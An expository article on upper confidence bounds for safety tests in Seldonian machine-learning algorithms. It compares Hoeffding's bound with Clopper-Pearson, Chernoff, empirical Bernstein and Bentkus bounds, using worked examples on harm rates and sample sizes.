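# Alternatives to the Hoeffding bound in safety tests for machine learning

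## What is a safety test, and what does the Hoeffding bound do in it?

A safety test is the last step of a family of machine-learning algorithms. It measures the harm a trained model does on data not used in training, and the algorithm returns the model only if the test shows with high confidence that its true average harm is at or below a limit the user set beforehand. The sample average alone can't show this, because a harmful model can look harmless on a lucky sample. The test therefore adds a margin for chance to the average. The sum is an *upper confidence bound*, a number computed from the data that should be at least as large as the true average harm with a chosen probability.

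The simplest margin comes from an inequality that the statistician Wassily Hoeffding published in 1963, in *Probability Inequalities for Sums of Bounded Random Variables*. The inequality holds for any independent data with a known range, but it tends to need far more data than necessary, which is the reason to look for replacements.

### A constraint on the algorithm

An ordinary learning algorithm searches for the model with the best score on some objective, such as the smallest prediction error. A user who also wants to rule out a certain harm has to write that wish into the objective or into the set of permitted models, and can only do so well by knowing a good deal about which models are harmful. Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues (2017), in *On Ensuring that Intelligent Machines Are Well-Behaved*, proposed to shift this burden to the designer of the algorithm. The user supplies a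 measure of undesirable behaviour, g, and a small probability, δ. The designer must then build an algorithm a that satisfies

Pr(g(a(D)) ≤ 0) ≥ 1 − δ.

D is the whole data set, and a(D) is the model that the algorithm a produces from it. A positive value of g means the model behaves undesirably. Subject to this constraint, the algorithm should do as well as it can on its main objective. The group called such algorithms *Seldonian*, after Hari Seldon, the mathematician in Isaac Asimov's *Foundation*. The framework became widely known through *Preventing undesirable behavior of intelligent machines*, a 2019 paper in *Science* by Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues. The project's website, Seldonian ML, lists insulin dosing and sepsis treatment among the applications.

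The user does not need to know the value of g for any model, only to recognise harm when it occurs. Each record used in the test gets a number Z_i, the *harm measure*, and the user sets a limit τ on its mean, so g is the true mean of Z minus τ. Often Z_i is 1 for harm and 0 for no harm, in which case it is called a *harm indicator*. UMass' *Advanced Topics*, part of a tutorial by the same research group, describes this kind of labelling. The framework does not protect against harms that nobody has defined.

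### What δ promises

The error level δ bounds the probability that the algorithm returns a model that breaks the safety limit, not the probability that the model harms someone. Suppose the model is a classifier that looks at scans of tumours, and the harm is calling a malignant tumour benign. If the limit τ is 5%, the classifier may miss at most 5% of malignant tumours. If δ = 0.05, the algorithm may return a classifier that exceeds this limit with probability at most 0.05. A classifier that misses 4% of malignant tumours meets the limit but still harms some patients.

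Only the data are random in the constraint, so once a model is trained, it either exceeds the limit or does not. The 2019 supplement by Thomas and colleagues explains that if many complete data sets are drawn and the algorithm is run on each, at most about 100δ% of the runs should produce a model that exceeds the limit.

δ also does not bound the share of harmful models among those the algorithm returns, and that share can be high when the training method rarely produces safe candidates. For example, suppose 1,000 runs produce 900 candidates over the limit and 100 under it. If the test wrongly passes 5% of the harmful candidates and correctly passes 40 of the safe ones, the algorithm returns 85 models, of which 45 are harmful. The guarantee still holds for δ = 0.05, because only 4.5% of all runs returned a harmful model.

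### Splitting the data

A Seldonian algorithm usually starts by dividing the data into *candidate data* and *safety data*. It uses the candidate data to pick a single model, the *candidate solution*. It then uses the safety data to compute the upper confidence bound on that model's mean harm, and returns the model if the bound is at or below τ. Otherwise it returns *No Solution Found*. Thomas and colleagues used 20% of the data to choose the candidate and 80% to test it in their first worked example, a linear regression.

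Without the split, the guarantee no longer holds. An algorithm that checks many models on the same records and keeps one that looks safe will tend to keep one that, by chance, looks safer on those records than it is. *Conformal Policy Control* (Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues, 2026) describes the same bias, in which selection favours estimates that understate the true risk. According to the 2019 supplement, if each of N models has a probability δ of looking safe by mistake, the probability of ending up with an unsafe one can be as large as Nδ, or 1 if Nδ exceeds 1. At δ = 0.05, it can reach 1 with twenty models. A candidate chosen on separate data is a fixed model with respect to the safety data, so testing it once keeps the error probability at δ.

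Splitting the data means that no part of it is used both to choose a candidate and to test it. *SNPL* (2025), a paper on choosing decision policies from noisy digital experiments, finds that standard approaches such as data splitting often lead to unstable choices, too little statistical power, or both. The best way to divide the data is an open problem, because too little candidate data gives a poor candidate and too little safety data gives a margin that no candidate can clear. Some designs avoid this kind of test altogether. The method of Prinster and colleagues keeps the expected loss below a tolerance by limiting how far a new policy may depart from a safe one. However, this guarantee applies to an average and does not ensure that the deployed policy is under the limit with probability 1 − δ.

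A Seldonian algorithm may return No Solution Found (NSF), which counts as safe because g(NSF) is defined to be ≤ 0. (The 2017 text prints the opposite sign, which would make every NSF result a violation.) An algorithm that always returned NSF would therefore be Seldonian but useless. Returning NSF does little harm when an acceptable policy is already in use. In the diabetes simulation in the *Science* paper, the fallback was the patient's existing insulin policy. The algorithm changed that policy only when it had enough evidence that low blood sugar would not become more common, which took between one and five months of simulated data. In 200 trials, it never made low blood sugar more common. A similar algorithm without the constraint often did, even though its objective penalised low blood sugar. The framework may not fit cases where a new decision has to be made and there is no fallback.

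### What the bound has to deliver

The error that matters most is a *false pass*, in which a candidate passes the test even though its true mean harm exceeds τ. This can happen only if the upper bound is at or below τ, and therefore below the true mean. If the bound falls below the true mean with probability at most δ, a false pass also has probability at most δ, and the algorithm's guarantee holds for any candidate.

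The test's reliability therefore depends on how often the bound is right. A bound's *coverage* is the actual probability, for a given distribution and sample size, that the bound is at least the true mean. A *guaranteed bound*, such as Hoeffding's, has coverage of at least 1 − δ at every sample size and for every distribution that meets its stated assumptions. An *approximate bound*, such as Student's t or the bootstrap, has coverage that only approaches 1 − δ as the sample grows. Algorithms that rely on approximate bounds are called *quasi-Seldonian*.

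### Hoeffding's inequality

Let Z_1 to Z_m be the harm measures of m safety observations, each between a and b. Hoeffding's upper bound on the true mean is

sample mean + (b − a) · sqrt(ln(1/δ) / (2m)).

The margin depends on the range, the error level and the number of observations. Nothing else about the data enters.

The derivation is short. Write μ for the true mean and ask how likely it is that the sample mean falls short of μ by t or more. For any positive number s, this is the event that exp(s · Σ(μ_i − Z_i)) is at least exp(smt), where μ_i is the expected value of Z_i and μ is the average of the μ_i. Markov's inequality states that a non-negative quantity reaches a level c with probability at most its expectation divided by c. Because the observations are independent, the expectation of the exponential of the sum splits into a product, and so

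Pr(μ − sample mean ≥ t) ≤ exp(−smt) · Π E[exp(s(μ_i − Z_i))].

Each factor in the product is an exponential moment, and Hoeffding's lemma limits it. As TU Berlin's *Hoeffding's Inequality* gives the lemma, a variable with mean zero and a range of width b − a has an exponential moment of at most exp(s²(b − a)²/8). The proof rests on the convexity of the exponential function: between the two ends of the range the curve lies below the straight line that joins its endpoints, and the expectation of a straight line depends only on the mean. With the lemma in place, the whole right-hand side is at most

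exp(−smt + ms²(b − a)²/8).

We can still choose s, and the exponent is smallest at s = 4t/(b − a)², where the bound becomes exp(−2mt²/(b − a)²). Setting this equal to δ and solving for t gives the margin above.

The Hoeffding bound assumes that the observations are independent and that their range is known in advance. Ten scans of the same patient are not ten independent observations, and nothing in the formula reveals the mistake if someone enters them as such. The largest value in the sample cannot serve as b, the upper end of the range, because the next value may be larger. A harm indicator ranges from 0 to 1 by definition. For a financial loss or the length of a hospital stay, someone has to justify the upper end, and the margin grows in proportion to it, even if values near that end almost never occur. When the observations have different ranges, the sum of the squared widths replaces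 m(b − a)², as in MathWorld's *Hoeffding Inequality*.

The observations can come from different distributions, in which case the inequality bounds the average of their means. Suppose half of the scans come from a hospital where the classifier misses 1% of malignant tumours and half from one where it misses 7%. The average is 4%, so the classifier can properly pass a test with a 5% limit even though it exceeds that limit at the second hospital. The test covers only the mixture that produced the safety data. If the second hospital later supplies more than two-thirds of the scans, the average rises above 5%.

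### The running example

Let the limit be τ = 5% and the error level δ = 0.05, and let each safety observation be a harm indicator, so that b − a = 1. The candidate passes if the sample mean plus sqrt(ln 20 / (2m)) is at most 0.05. Solving for m gives

m ≥ ln(1/δ) / (2 · (τ − sample mean)²),

where ln 20 is about 2.996. With no harm observed at all, the right-hand side is 2.996 / (2 · 0.0025), or 599.1, so the test needs 600 observations. With 2% observed it needs 1,665. The total in the last column assumes that 80% of the records go to the test.

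| Limit τ | Harm observed | Gap | Safety observations needed | Total records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0% | 5 points | 600 | 750 |
| 5% | 2% | 3 points | 1,665 | 2,082 |
| 5% | 4% | 1 point | 14,979 | 18,724 |
| 1% | 0% | 1 point | 14,979 | 18,724 |

The number of observations needed grows with the inverse square of the gap between the observed harm and the limit. Even for a model with no observed harm, tightening the limit from 5% to 1% multiplies the number by 25, to about 14,980. The error level δ matters much less because it enters through a logarithm. Lowering it from 0.05 to 0.01 raises the first figure in the table from 600 to 922.

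### Why the margin is so wide

The Hoeffding bound's margin is wide mostly because Hoeffding's lemma allows for the largest variance that data in a given range can have. For a variable with mean zero and values between a and b, the lemma limits the exponential moment to exp(s²(b − a)²/8). A normal variable with mean zero and variance v has an exponential moment of exactly exp(s²v/2), which equals the lemma's limit when v = (b − a)²/4. This is the largest variance possible in that range, and only a variable that takes each of the two end values half the time has it. The margin is therefore wide enough for data as noisy as coin flips, whatever the variance of the actual data.

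Safety tests are mostly about rare harm, and the rarer the harm, the more the Hoeffding bound overstates the noise. A harm indicator with a true rate p has variance p(1 − p), but Hoeffding's margin allows for a variance of 0.25, which is that of a fair coin flip. At p = 5% the true variance is 0.0475, so the margin allows for 5.3 times the actual variance. At 2% the factor is about 13, and at 1% about 25.

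A second, smaller loss comes from the derivation. Bentkus (2004), in *On Hoeffding's inequalities*, recounts that Hoeffding's results stood unimproved until 1995, when the mathematician Michel Talagrand inserted missing factors into two of the theorems. This loss occurs even for a fair coin, which has the largest possible variance. At δ = 0.05, Hoeffding's margin is about 1.22/√m, while the normal approximation, which is accurate for a fair coin and a large m, gives 0.82/√m. The data needed grow with the square of the margin, so Hoeffding's bound requires 2.2 times as much data. For a harm rate of 5%, the two losses together multiply the data needed by nearly 12.

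The running example shows how far the test's real error rate can fall below the permitted one. With 600 safety observations, Hoeffding's test passes a candidate only if none of them shows harm. A classifier with a true harm rate just above 5% would pass with probability 0.95^600, about 4 in 100 trillion, although the user had agreed to a false pass in one run out of twenty. With 1,665 observations, the test allows up to 33 harms, but a classifier with a 5% harm rate would produce about 83 on average, more than five standard deviations higher.

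### What a loose bound costs

A loose bound leaves the test safe but makes it reject more good models. A classifier with a true harm rate of 0.1%, one-fiftieth of the limit, has only a 55% chance of passing with 600 observations, because a single harm is enough to fail it. A classifier with a true rate of 2% passes about once in 180,000 attempts. With 1,665 observations, the second classifier would pass a little more than half of the time, and it would need roughly 2,200 to pass nine times out of ten. The developer must therefore either collect more data or accept No Solution Found more often, and trying again after a refusal generally requires new safety data. Thomas and colleagues acknowledged in their 2017 paper that inequalities like Hoeffding's can require an impractical amount of data on some problems.

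The bound also affects which model reaches the test. An algorithm that picked the candidate on performance alone would often pick one that fails. UMass' *A Simple Seldonian Algorithm* therefore restricts the search to models predicted to pass. It makes this prediction with the test's own formula, using statistics from the candidate data and, in the margin, the sample size of the safety data. In the 2017 regression algorithm, a model with a predicted bound above the limit receives a penalty larger than any possible prediction error, so it always ranks below models predicted to pass.

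Such predictions tend to be too optimistic because the search has already fitted the model to the data used to make them. The corrections so far are crude. The 2017 algorithm multiplies the predicted Hoeffding margin by √2. The tutorial, which uses Student's t, doubles its margin, and UMass calls this doubling a hack.

In the running example, the harm rate may be at most 5%. With 1,665 safety observations, Hoeffding's margin is 3 percentage points, so the search can consider only models with an observed harm rate of up to 2%. Widening the margin by a factor of √2 lowers that ceiling to about 0.76%. The search then excludes a more accurate classifier with an observed harm rate of 1.5% before the safety test, although its true rate may be well within the limit. With a narrower margin, the search could consider it.

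## Which bound suits a yes-or-no record of harm?

If each safety observation records only harm or no harm, the Hoeffding bound ignores something the tester knows. Many distributions between 0 and 1 share the same mean, but a harm indicator with mean p can have only one: it is 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise. When the m observations are independent and share the same p, the number of harms among them, K, follows the binomial distribution:

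Pr(K ≤ k) = Σ C(m, i) · p^i · (1 − p)^(m − i), summed over i from 0 to k.

Here C(m, i) is the number of ways to choose i observations out of m. A computer can evaluate this sum for any p, so the test does not need an inequality. In 1934 the statisticians Charles Clopper and Egon Pearson used the sum to construct a confidence interval, and a safety test needs only the upper end of that interval.

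### Inverting the binomial

Suppose the safety data contain k harms. The higher the true rate, the less likely such a low count becomes. The Clopper-Pearson upper bound is the rate p at which the probability of k or fewer harms has dropped to exactly δ. (If every observation shows harm, the bound is 1.)

The bound's coverage is at least 1 − δ. For a true rate p, let c be the largest count for which Pr(K ≤ c) is below δ. The bound is below p exactly when K is at most c, which happens with probability below δ.

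The bound also has a compact form. Draw m random numbers uniformly between 0 and 1. The number of draws at or below p has the same binomial distribution as K. At most k draws land there exactly when the (k + 1)th smallest draw exceeds p, and that draw follows a beta distribution with parameters k + 1 and m − k. Therefore

upper bound = the (1 − δ) quantile of Beta(k + 1, m − k).

Most statistical software can compute this quantile, but a safety test doesn't need it. The candidate passes if Pr(K ≤ k), computed at p = τ, is at most δ. Checking this directly helps with large samples and small error levels, where Kueffner, Meggendorfer and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Sequences for Online Statistical Model Checking of Markov Decision Processes*, had numerical problems with the inverse beta function. They also set the whole interval to [0, 1] when k = 0, although only the lower end is undefined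 in that case. A safety test that copied this convention would reject every candidate with no recorded harm.

*Exact, narrow and fast* (2026) explains that statisticians call the Clopper-Pearson interval exact because its coverage is guaranteed. Its upper end is therefore a guaranteed bound. Gaffke's bound also handles harm measures between 0 and 1. For yes-or-no data it reduces to Clopper-Pearson, a known result that *Gaffke's confidence interval for the mean of bounded data* (2026) restates.

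### When the sample shows no harm

With k = 0 the sum has a single term, (1 − p)^m. Setting it equal to δ gives

upper bound = 1 − δ^(1/m).

Since δ^(1/m) equals exp(−ln(1/δ)/m), and 1 − exp(−x) is slightly smaller than x for small x, the bound 1 − δ^(1/m) is just under ln(1/δ)/m. At δ = 0.05, ln(1/δ) is 2.996, so the harm rate after m observations without harm is at most about 3/m (the *rule of three*). With 300 harmless scans, this bound is 1%, while Hoeffding's is 7.1%. At δ = 0.01, the bound rises to about 4.6/m.

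When no harm is observed, the exact test's bound shrinks in proportion to 1/m, where m is the number of observations, while Hoeffding's shrinks only in proportion to 1/√m. This difference matters more for stricter limits. The exact test needs 59 observations for a limit of 5%, 299 for 1% and 2,995 for 0.1%. Hoeffding's test needs 600, 14,979 and about 1.5 million.

### The running example

The table gives the fewest safety observations a candidate needs to pass at τ = 5% and δ = 0.05. The third column is for a bound explained below.

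| Harms observed | Clopper-Pearson | Chernoff, relative-entropy form | Hoeffding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59 | 59 | 600 |
| 1 | 93 | 113 | 639 |
| 2 | 124 | 151 | 677 |
| 3 | 153 | 186 | 715 |
| 4 | 181 | 218 | 751 |

Good models also pass the exact test more often than Hoeffding's. With 600 observations, a model can pass the exact test with up to 20 harms, but it can pass Hoeffding's only with none. With 311 observations, the exact test allows up to nine harms, and a classifier with a true harm rate of 2% passes nine times out of ten. Hoeffding's test needs roughly 2,200 observations to pass the same classifier as often.

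The exact test also makes it easier to find a candidate that passes. With 1,665 safety observations, a candidate can pass with an observed harm rate of up to about 4.1%, compared with 2% under the Hoeffding bound.

### The Chernoff bound

The Chernoff bound, named after the statistician Herman Chernoff, lies between the other two. Its derivation starts like Hoeffding's, with Markov's inequality applied to an exponential, but it uses the actual exponential moment of a harm indicator, 1 − p + p · exp(−s), where Hoeffding's lemma substitutes a worst case. For an observed rate q below p, this gives

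Pr(sample mean ≤ q) ≤ [exp(sq) · (1 − p + p · exp(−s))]^m.

The best choice of s satisfies exp(−s) = q(1 − p) / (p(1 − q)), and the right-hand side becomes exp(−m · KL(q, p)), where

KL(q, p) = q · ln(q/p) + (1 − q) · ln((1 − q)/(1 − p)).

This quantity is the *relative entropy*, or Kullback-Leibler divergence. It measures how poorly a rate of p fits data with an observed rate of q, and it is zero when the two rates are equal. The upper confidence bound is the largest p for which m · KL(q, p) is at most ln(1/δ).

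Hoeffding's inequality follows from the Chernoff bound by Pinsker's inequality, which states that KL(q, p) ≥ 2(p − q)². The two sides are equal at p = q, and as p rises from there, the left side grows at the rate (p − q)/(p(1 − p)) and the right side at 4(p − q). The left side always grows at least as fast because p(1 − p) never exceeds 1/4, the variance of a fair coin. Hoeffding's bound uses that maximum in place of p(1 − p). With q = 2% and p = 5%, the relative entropy is 0.01214 and Pinsker's lower limit is 0.0018, so at an observed rate of 2% the Chernoff bound needs about 247 observations and Hoeffding's needs 1,665. The exact test already passes a candidate with 4 harms in 200 observations, which is also a rate of 2%.

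When no harm is observed, KL(0, p) equals −ln(1 − p), so the Chernoff bound and the exact bound coincide. When some harm is observed, the Chernoff bound needs roughly a fifth more data in this example. However, it remains valid when the harm measure takes values between 0 and 1 because, by convexity, a yes-or-no measure is the worst case for a given mean.

### Is the exact bound ever worse than Hoeffding's?

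Kueffner and colleagues proved in 2026 that the Clopper-Pearson interval always lies inside Hoeffding's. For the upper end, suppose the true rate of harm equals Hoeffding's bound, which is the observed rate plus the margin. By Hoeffding's inequality, the probability of seeing no more harms than were observed is then at most the permitted error. The Clopper-Pearson bound is the rate at which this probability equals the permitted error. Since the probability falls as the rate rises, the Clopper-Pearson bound cannot be higher than Hoeffding's. The proof splits the error between the two ends of an interval, but the same argument works for a one-sided bound with error δ.

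The argument is older than that paper. *On the expected runtime of multiple testing algorithms with bounded error* (2018) used it to derive an upper limit on the length of Clopper-Pearson intervals and credited a similar proof from 2014. So when harm indicators are independent and share a common rate, a tester can replace Hoeffding's bound with the exact one without losing validity or needing more data.

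### Counts come in whole numbers

The exact test is still slightly conservative. At a true harm rate of 5%, 600 observations contain 20 or fewer harms with probability 3.2%, and 21 or fewer with probability 5.01%. Because 5.01% is just over the permitted 5%, the test can accept at most 20 harms, which leaves more than a third of the permitted error unused. With 601 observations it can accept 21 harms, and the probability of a false pass rises to 4.9%.

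In small samples, these steps mean that adding observations can lower a classifier's chance of passing. From 59 to 92 observations the test permits no harms, so each added observation is only another chance to fail. A classifier with a true rate of 1% passes 55% of the time with 59 observations, 40% with 92 and 76% with 93. It helps to choose a sample size at which the permitted count has just gone up, but the developer has to choose it before seeing the results. A developer who tests at 59 observations and, on finding one harm, collects 34 more and tests again has a false-pass probability of up to 7.5%.

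Several approximate intervals try to recover the unused error:

- Wilson's interval replaces the binomial with a normal distribution whose variance is that of the rate being tested. For a safety test, the observed rate must lie at least 1.645 standard errors below τ, where the standard error is sqrt(τ(1 − τ)/m).
- The mid-p interval counts only half of the probability of the observed count, so a candidate passes if Pr(K < k) + ½ · Pr(K = k), computed at τ, is at most δ.
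- The Jeffreys interval comes from Bayesian statistics. Its upper bound is the (1 − δ) quantile of Beta(k + ½, m − k + ½).

Thulin (2013), in *The cost of using exact confidence intervals for a binomial proportion*, describes a choice between an interval with at least the nominal coverage for every rate and a shorter one that reaches that level on average but may fall below it for some rates. In a safety test, the candidate's true rate is unknown, so it could be one of those. The next table shows the smallest samples with which a candidate with no observed harm passes at the 5% limit, and how often a classifier with a true rate just above the limit would pass with those sample sizes.

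| Method | Observations needed | Probability of a false pass |
|---|---|---|
| Clopper-Pearson | 59 | 4.8% |
| Wilson | 52 | 6.9% |
| Mid-p | 45 | 9.9% |
| Jeffreys | 38 | 14.2% |

The saving here comes entirely from exceeding the permitted error. In larger samples, both the saving and the excess error are small. With 600 observations, Wilson's method and mid-p each accept 21 harms, one more than the exact test, and the false-pass probability is 5.01%. An algorithm that uses any of the three approximate methods is quasi-Seldonian. Student's t does even worse on a sample without harm, where its margin is zero.

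### If some observations carry more risk than others

The binomial distribution assumes that every observation has the same probability of harm. Individual cases in safety data rarely do, since some tumours are harder to recognise than others. The assumption still holds if the records are random draws from a single population, because each draw has the same overall probability of harm before anyone knows which tumour it will be. It fails when the tester fixes the mixture, for example by taking half of the scans from each of two hospitals.

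Unequal risks make a false pass slightly less likely when passing requires a sample without harm. The probability of no harm is the product of the factors (1 − p_i), and for a given average this product is largest when all the factors are equal. Suppose the classifier misses 1% of malignant tumours at one hospital and 9% at the other. The probability of no misses in 30 scans from each is 4.4%, compared with 4.6% for 60 scans with a uniform 5% miss rate.

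Hoeffding proved a general version in 1956. If the harm probabilities of m observations average p, a count of c or fewer harms is no more likely than under a binomial distribution with rate p, provided that c is at most mp − 1. All the passing counts in the running example satisfy this condition. With 181 observations, for instance, mp − 1 is 8.05 when p is at the limit, and the test allows at most 4 harms.

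One-sided Clopper-Pearson bounds are not always valid for unequal probabilities, as Mattner and Tasto (2014) showed in *Confidence intervals for average success probabilities*. Some papers had concluded otherwise from Hoeffding's discussion, a mistake that Mattner and Tasto traced to an unclear remark in his 1956 paper. For an error level of 25% or less, the upper bound needs correcting only when all observations but one show harm. It should then be 1 − δ/m instead of (1 − δ)^(1/m). Even without the correction, coverage at δ = 0.05 stays above 94.8%, and the exception has no practical effect here because no candidate with such a record would pass a safety test. The same reasoning covers scans drawn without replacement from a finite archive, because the number of harms in such a draw has the distribution of a sum of independent indicators with unequal probabilities. Like Hoeffding's bound,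 the Clopper-Pearson bound still requires independence.

### A comparison on language models

*COIN* (Wang, Duan and colleagues, 2025) used both bounds to decide which answers a language model should give. Each answer gets an uncertainty score, and the system gives only answers that score below a threshold. The harm is a wrong answer among those given. On held-out calibration questions, the method computes an upper confidence bound on the error rate for one threshold at a time, from strict to lenient, and keeps the last threshold before the bound first exceeds the limit. This order allows it to test many thresholds on the same data, because it can choose an unsafe threshold only if it accepts the first unsafe one in the sequence, which happens with probability at most δ.

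The experiments tested five language models of 3 to 14 billion parameters on 10,956 multiple-choice questions from CommonsenseQA and 2,000 open questions from TriviaQA. The group used half of the questions for calibration and half for testing, set δ to 0.05, and averaged the results over 100 trials. The average error rate on the test questions stayed below the limit with both bounds. It came close to the limit with Clopper-Pearson and stayed further below it with Hoeffding, as expected from Hoeffding's wider margin.

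The group also measured how many of each model's correct answers the system kept. With Clopper-Pearson and a limit of 15%, it kept 85% of Qwen2.5-14B's correct answers on CommonsenseQA, 36 percentage points more than with an earlier method called conformal alignment. However, Clopper-Pearson seemed to do worse than Hoeffding. For Vicuna-13B at a limit of 25%, Wang and colleagues report that the system kept 92% of correct answers with Hoeffding and 79% with Clopper-Pearson.

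The likely cause of this result is the scoring rule, which gives a trial zero whenever the error rate on the test questions exceeds the 25% limit. The test half is a random sample, so a threshold whose true error rate is just under 25% will often show more than 25% there. Hoeffding's wider margin means it gets these zeros less often. The tighter Clopper-Pearson bound cannot cause the result directly, because on the same calibration data it is never above Hoeffding's, so it permits a threshold at least as lenient and keeps at least as many answers. Since the guarantee concerns the true error rate, a fair comparison would count the correct answers kept in every trial and report separately how often the true rate exceeded the limit.

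## How much does it help to use the observed variance?

The exact binomial test works only when each observation records harm or no harm, but many harms come in degrees. A model that outlines tumours on scans may miss 2% of one tumour's area and 30% of another's, so Z can be any number between 0 and 1. The mean then no longer determines the distribution. Hoeffding's bound is still valid, but it allows for the largest possible variance, 1/4, even when almost all the values lie close together.

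### Bennett's and Bernstein's inequalities

Suppose first that the tester knows the variance of Z, written σ², and that Z lies between 0 and 1. Bennett's inequality starts like Hoeffding's, with Markov's inequality and an exponential moment, but it uses the variance to limit that moment. Let X = μ − Z, which has mean zero and is at most 1. The function (exp(x) − 1 − x)/x² increases with x, so for any positive s

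exp(sX) ≤ 1 + sX + X² · (exp(s) − 1 − s).

Taking expectations removes the middle term and turns X² into σ². Since 1 + y is at most exp(y), the exponential moment is at most exp(σ² · (exp(s) − 1 − s)). For small s this is close to exp(s²σ²/2). Hoeffding's lemma gives the same expression with σ² set to 1/4, whatever the true variance is.

With the best choice of s, the probability that the sample mean falls short of μ by t or more is at most exp(−mσ² · h(t/σ²)), where h(u) = (1 + u) · ln(1 + u) − u. As *Intrinsic-dimension empirical Bernstein inequalities for bounded self-adjoint operators* (2026) points out, h has no inverse in closed form. Bernstein's inequality replaces h with a simpler and slightly smaller function, which makes the bound easier to use and a little wider. A similar simplification gives the upper bound

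sample mean + sqrt(2σ² · ln(1/δ) / m) + ln(1/δ) / (3m).

The first term of the margin is 2σ times Hoeffding's margin, so it shrinks with the standard deviation σ and equals Hoeffding's margin when σ² is 1/4. The second term covers rare large values, which can occur even when the variance is tiny, and it shrinks quickly, in proportion to 1/m. If the variance were known to be 0.0196, the variance of an indicator that records harm in 2% of cases, a candidate with 2% observed harm would pass the 5% limit with 192 observations, compared with 1,665 for Hoeffding's test.

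### Replacing the unknown variance

In practice the tester has only the sample variance σ̂², the sum of squared distances from the sample mean divided by m − 1. Inserting it into Bennett's formula would break the guarantee. After 20 scans without harm, the sample variance is zero and the margin is just under 5%, so the candidate would pass. But a classifier with a 5% harm rate produces 20 harmless scans 36% of the time.

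Maurer and Pontil (2009), in *Empirical Bernstein Bounds and Sample Variance Penalization*, solved this by also bounding the error in the sample variance. They showed that, with probability at least 1 − δ/2,

σ ≤ σ̂ + sqrt(2 · ln(2/δ) / (m − 1)).

The proof uses the fact that changing a single observation can move the sample variance only a little, and that these possible movements are themselves small when the variance is small. Bennett's inequality, also applied at level δ/2, holds with the true σ. By the union bound, the probability that at least one of the two statements fails is at most δ. Substituting the first into the second gives, for a range from a to b, the upper bound

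sample mean + sqrt(2σ̂² · ln(2/δ) / m) + 7(b − a) · ln(2/δ) / (3(m − 1)).

This is called an *empirical Bernstein bound*. The union bound turns ln(1/δ) into ln(2/δ). The factor 7/3 is Bennett's original 1/3 plus 2 to allow for error in σ̂.

The first margin term measures the noise observed in the sample. The second protects against noise that is missing from the sample, such as a severe harm that occurs once in a hundred cases and happened not to occur in the safety data. This second term depends on the range, not on the observed values, so a needlessly high upper limit b still means more data is needed, though the increase is smaller than with Hoeffding's bound.

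Published formulas often describe a two-sided interval, but a safety test needs only the upper end. *Performance uncertainty in medical image analysis* (2026), a large study of confidence intervals in medical imaging, uses a two-sided formula, which has ln(4/α) in place of ln(2/δ). Using the two-sided formula by mistake would raise the smallest sample that can pass in the running example from 174 to 206.

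### The running example

If no harm is observed, the sample variance is zero and only the last term remains. At δ = 0.05, ln(2/δ) is 3.689, so the margin is 8.607/(m − 1), and the candidate passes the 5% limit with 174 observations. With 2% observed harm, it needs about 600. At that sample size the two margin terms are nearly equal, at 1.55 and 1.44 percentage points.

These numbers are well below Hoeffding's 600 and 1,665, and the advantage grows as the limit gets stricter. For a 1% limit and no observed harm, the Maurer-Pontil bound needs 862 observations and Hoeffding's needs 14,979. A classifier with a true harm rate of 2% passes the 5% limit nine times out of ten with roughly 900 observations, compared with about 2,200 under Hoeffding's bound.

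The test is still very conservative. With 174 observations, a classifier with a 5% harm rate passes about once in 7,500 runs, although the user accepted it passing once in 20. For yes-or-no harm, there is also no reason to use this bound, because the sample variance follows from the mean and adds no information, and the exact binomial test needs only 59 observations.

The Maurer-Pontil bound is more useful for graded harm. Suppose a tumour-outlining model misses 4% of the tumour area on average, with a standard deviation of 3 percentage points. The model needs 1,137 observations to pass a 5% limit with the Maurer-Pontil bound and 14,979 with Hoeffding's. If the variance were known, it would need 205 with Bennett's bound. Most of the gap between Maurer-Pontil and Bennett comes from the last term of the Maurer-Pontil bound, which makes up three-quarters of its margin at 1,137 observations.

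The variance can also influence which candidate reaches the test. Maurer and Pontil proposed choosing models by average loss plus a multiple of the sample standard deviation divided by √m, which they called *sample variance penalization*. Similarly, a Seldonian algorithm that uses their bound to predict the result of the safety test favours the candidate whose harm varies less when two have the same average harm, because that candidate needs less data to pass.

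### When Hoeffding's bound is narrower

In small samples the Maurer-Pontil bound is worse than Hoeffding's. Its last term shrinks as 1/m, faster than Hoeffding's 1/√m, but is much larger when m is small. With 30 observations between 0 and 1 and δ = 0.05, that term alone is 0.297, while Hoeffding's whole margin is 0.223. The table shows where the Maurer-Pontil bound becomes tighter under the same settings.

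| Sample variance | Harm rate with this variance | Observations from which Maurer-Pontil is narrower |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 52 |
| 0.0196 | 2% | 107 |
| 0.0475 | 5% | 188 |
| 0.1 | 11% | 559 |
| 0.2 | 28% | about 885,000 |
| 0.25 | 50% | never |

Above a variance of about 0.203, Hoeffding's bound is narrower than Maurer and Pontil's at every sample size, because the ln(2/δ) from the union bound widens their bound more than the measured variance narrows it. The cases where Hoeffding's bound is narrower hardly matter at a 5% limit, since a sample small enough to favour it is too small to pass a test based on either bound. They do matter at looser limits. With a limit of 20% and no observed harm, passing Hoeffding's test takes 38 observations and passing Maurer and Pontil's takes 45.

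A tester can't compute both bounds on the safety data and keep the lower one, because each may fail with probability δ and together they may fail with probability up to 2δ. The tester can instead estimate the variance from the candidate data and use it to choose a bound before the test, and the chosen bound keeps its guarantee.

In practice, the gain depends on the data. *Provably Robust Conformal Prediction with Improved Efficiency* (Yan, Romano and Weng, 2024) used Hoeffding's inequality to limit the sampling error of a score averaged over noisy copies of an image. The paper found that an empirical Bernstein bound would improve its results only slightly on the small image collections CIFAR10 and CIFAR100, but possibly by a lot on ImageNet.

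### Bentkus's inequality

Variance is only one source of waste in Hoeffding's bound. The exponential in Markov's inequality also overstates the tail probability, and Bennett's inequality shares this fault. Bentkus avoided most of that loss by comparing the sum directly with a binomial count. If m independent observations lie between 0 and 1 and their means average p, then for every whole number k

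Pr(Z_1 + … + Z_m ≤ k) ≤ e · Pr(K ≤ k),

where K is binomial with m trials and rate p, and e is 2.718. Yes-or-no harm is therefore the worst case, up to a constant factor. The resulting safety test is easy to run: round the total harm up to a whole number, treat it as a count and apply the exact binomial test at an error level of δ/e, which is 1.84% for δ = 0.05.

There is little room to lower the constant. Bentkus's theorem also covers martingales, a class of dependent sequences for which the constant cannot be lower than 2. The best value for independent data is unknown, and *On the Bernstein-Hoeffding method* (2015) proposes an improvement on e.

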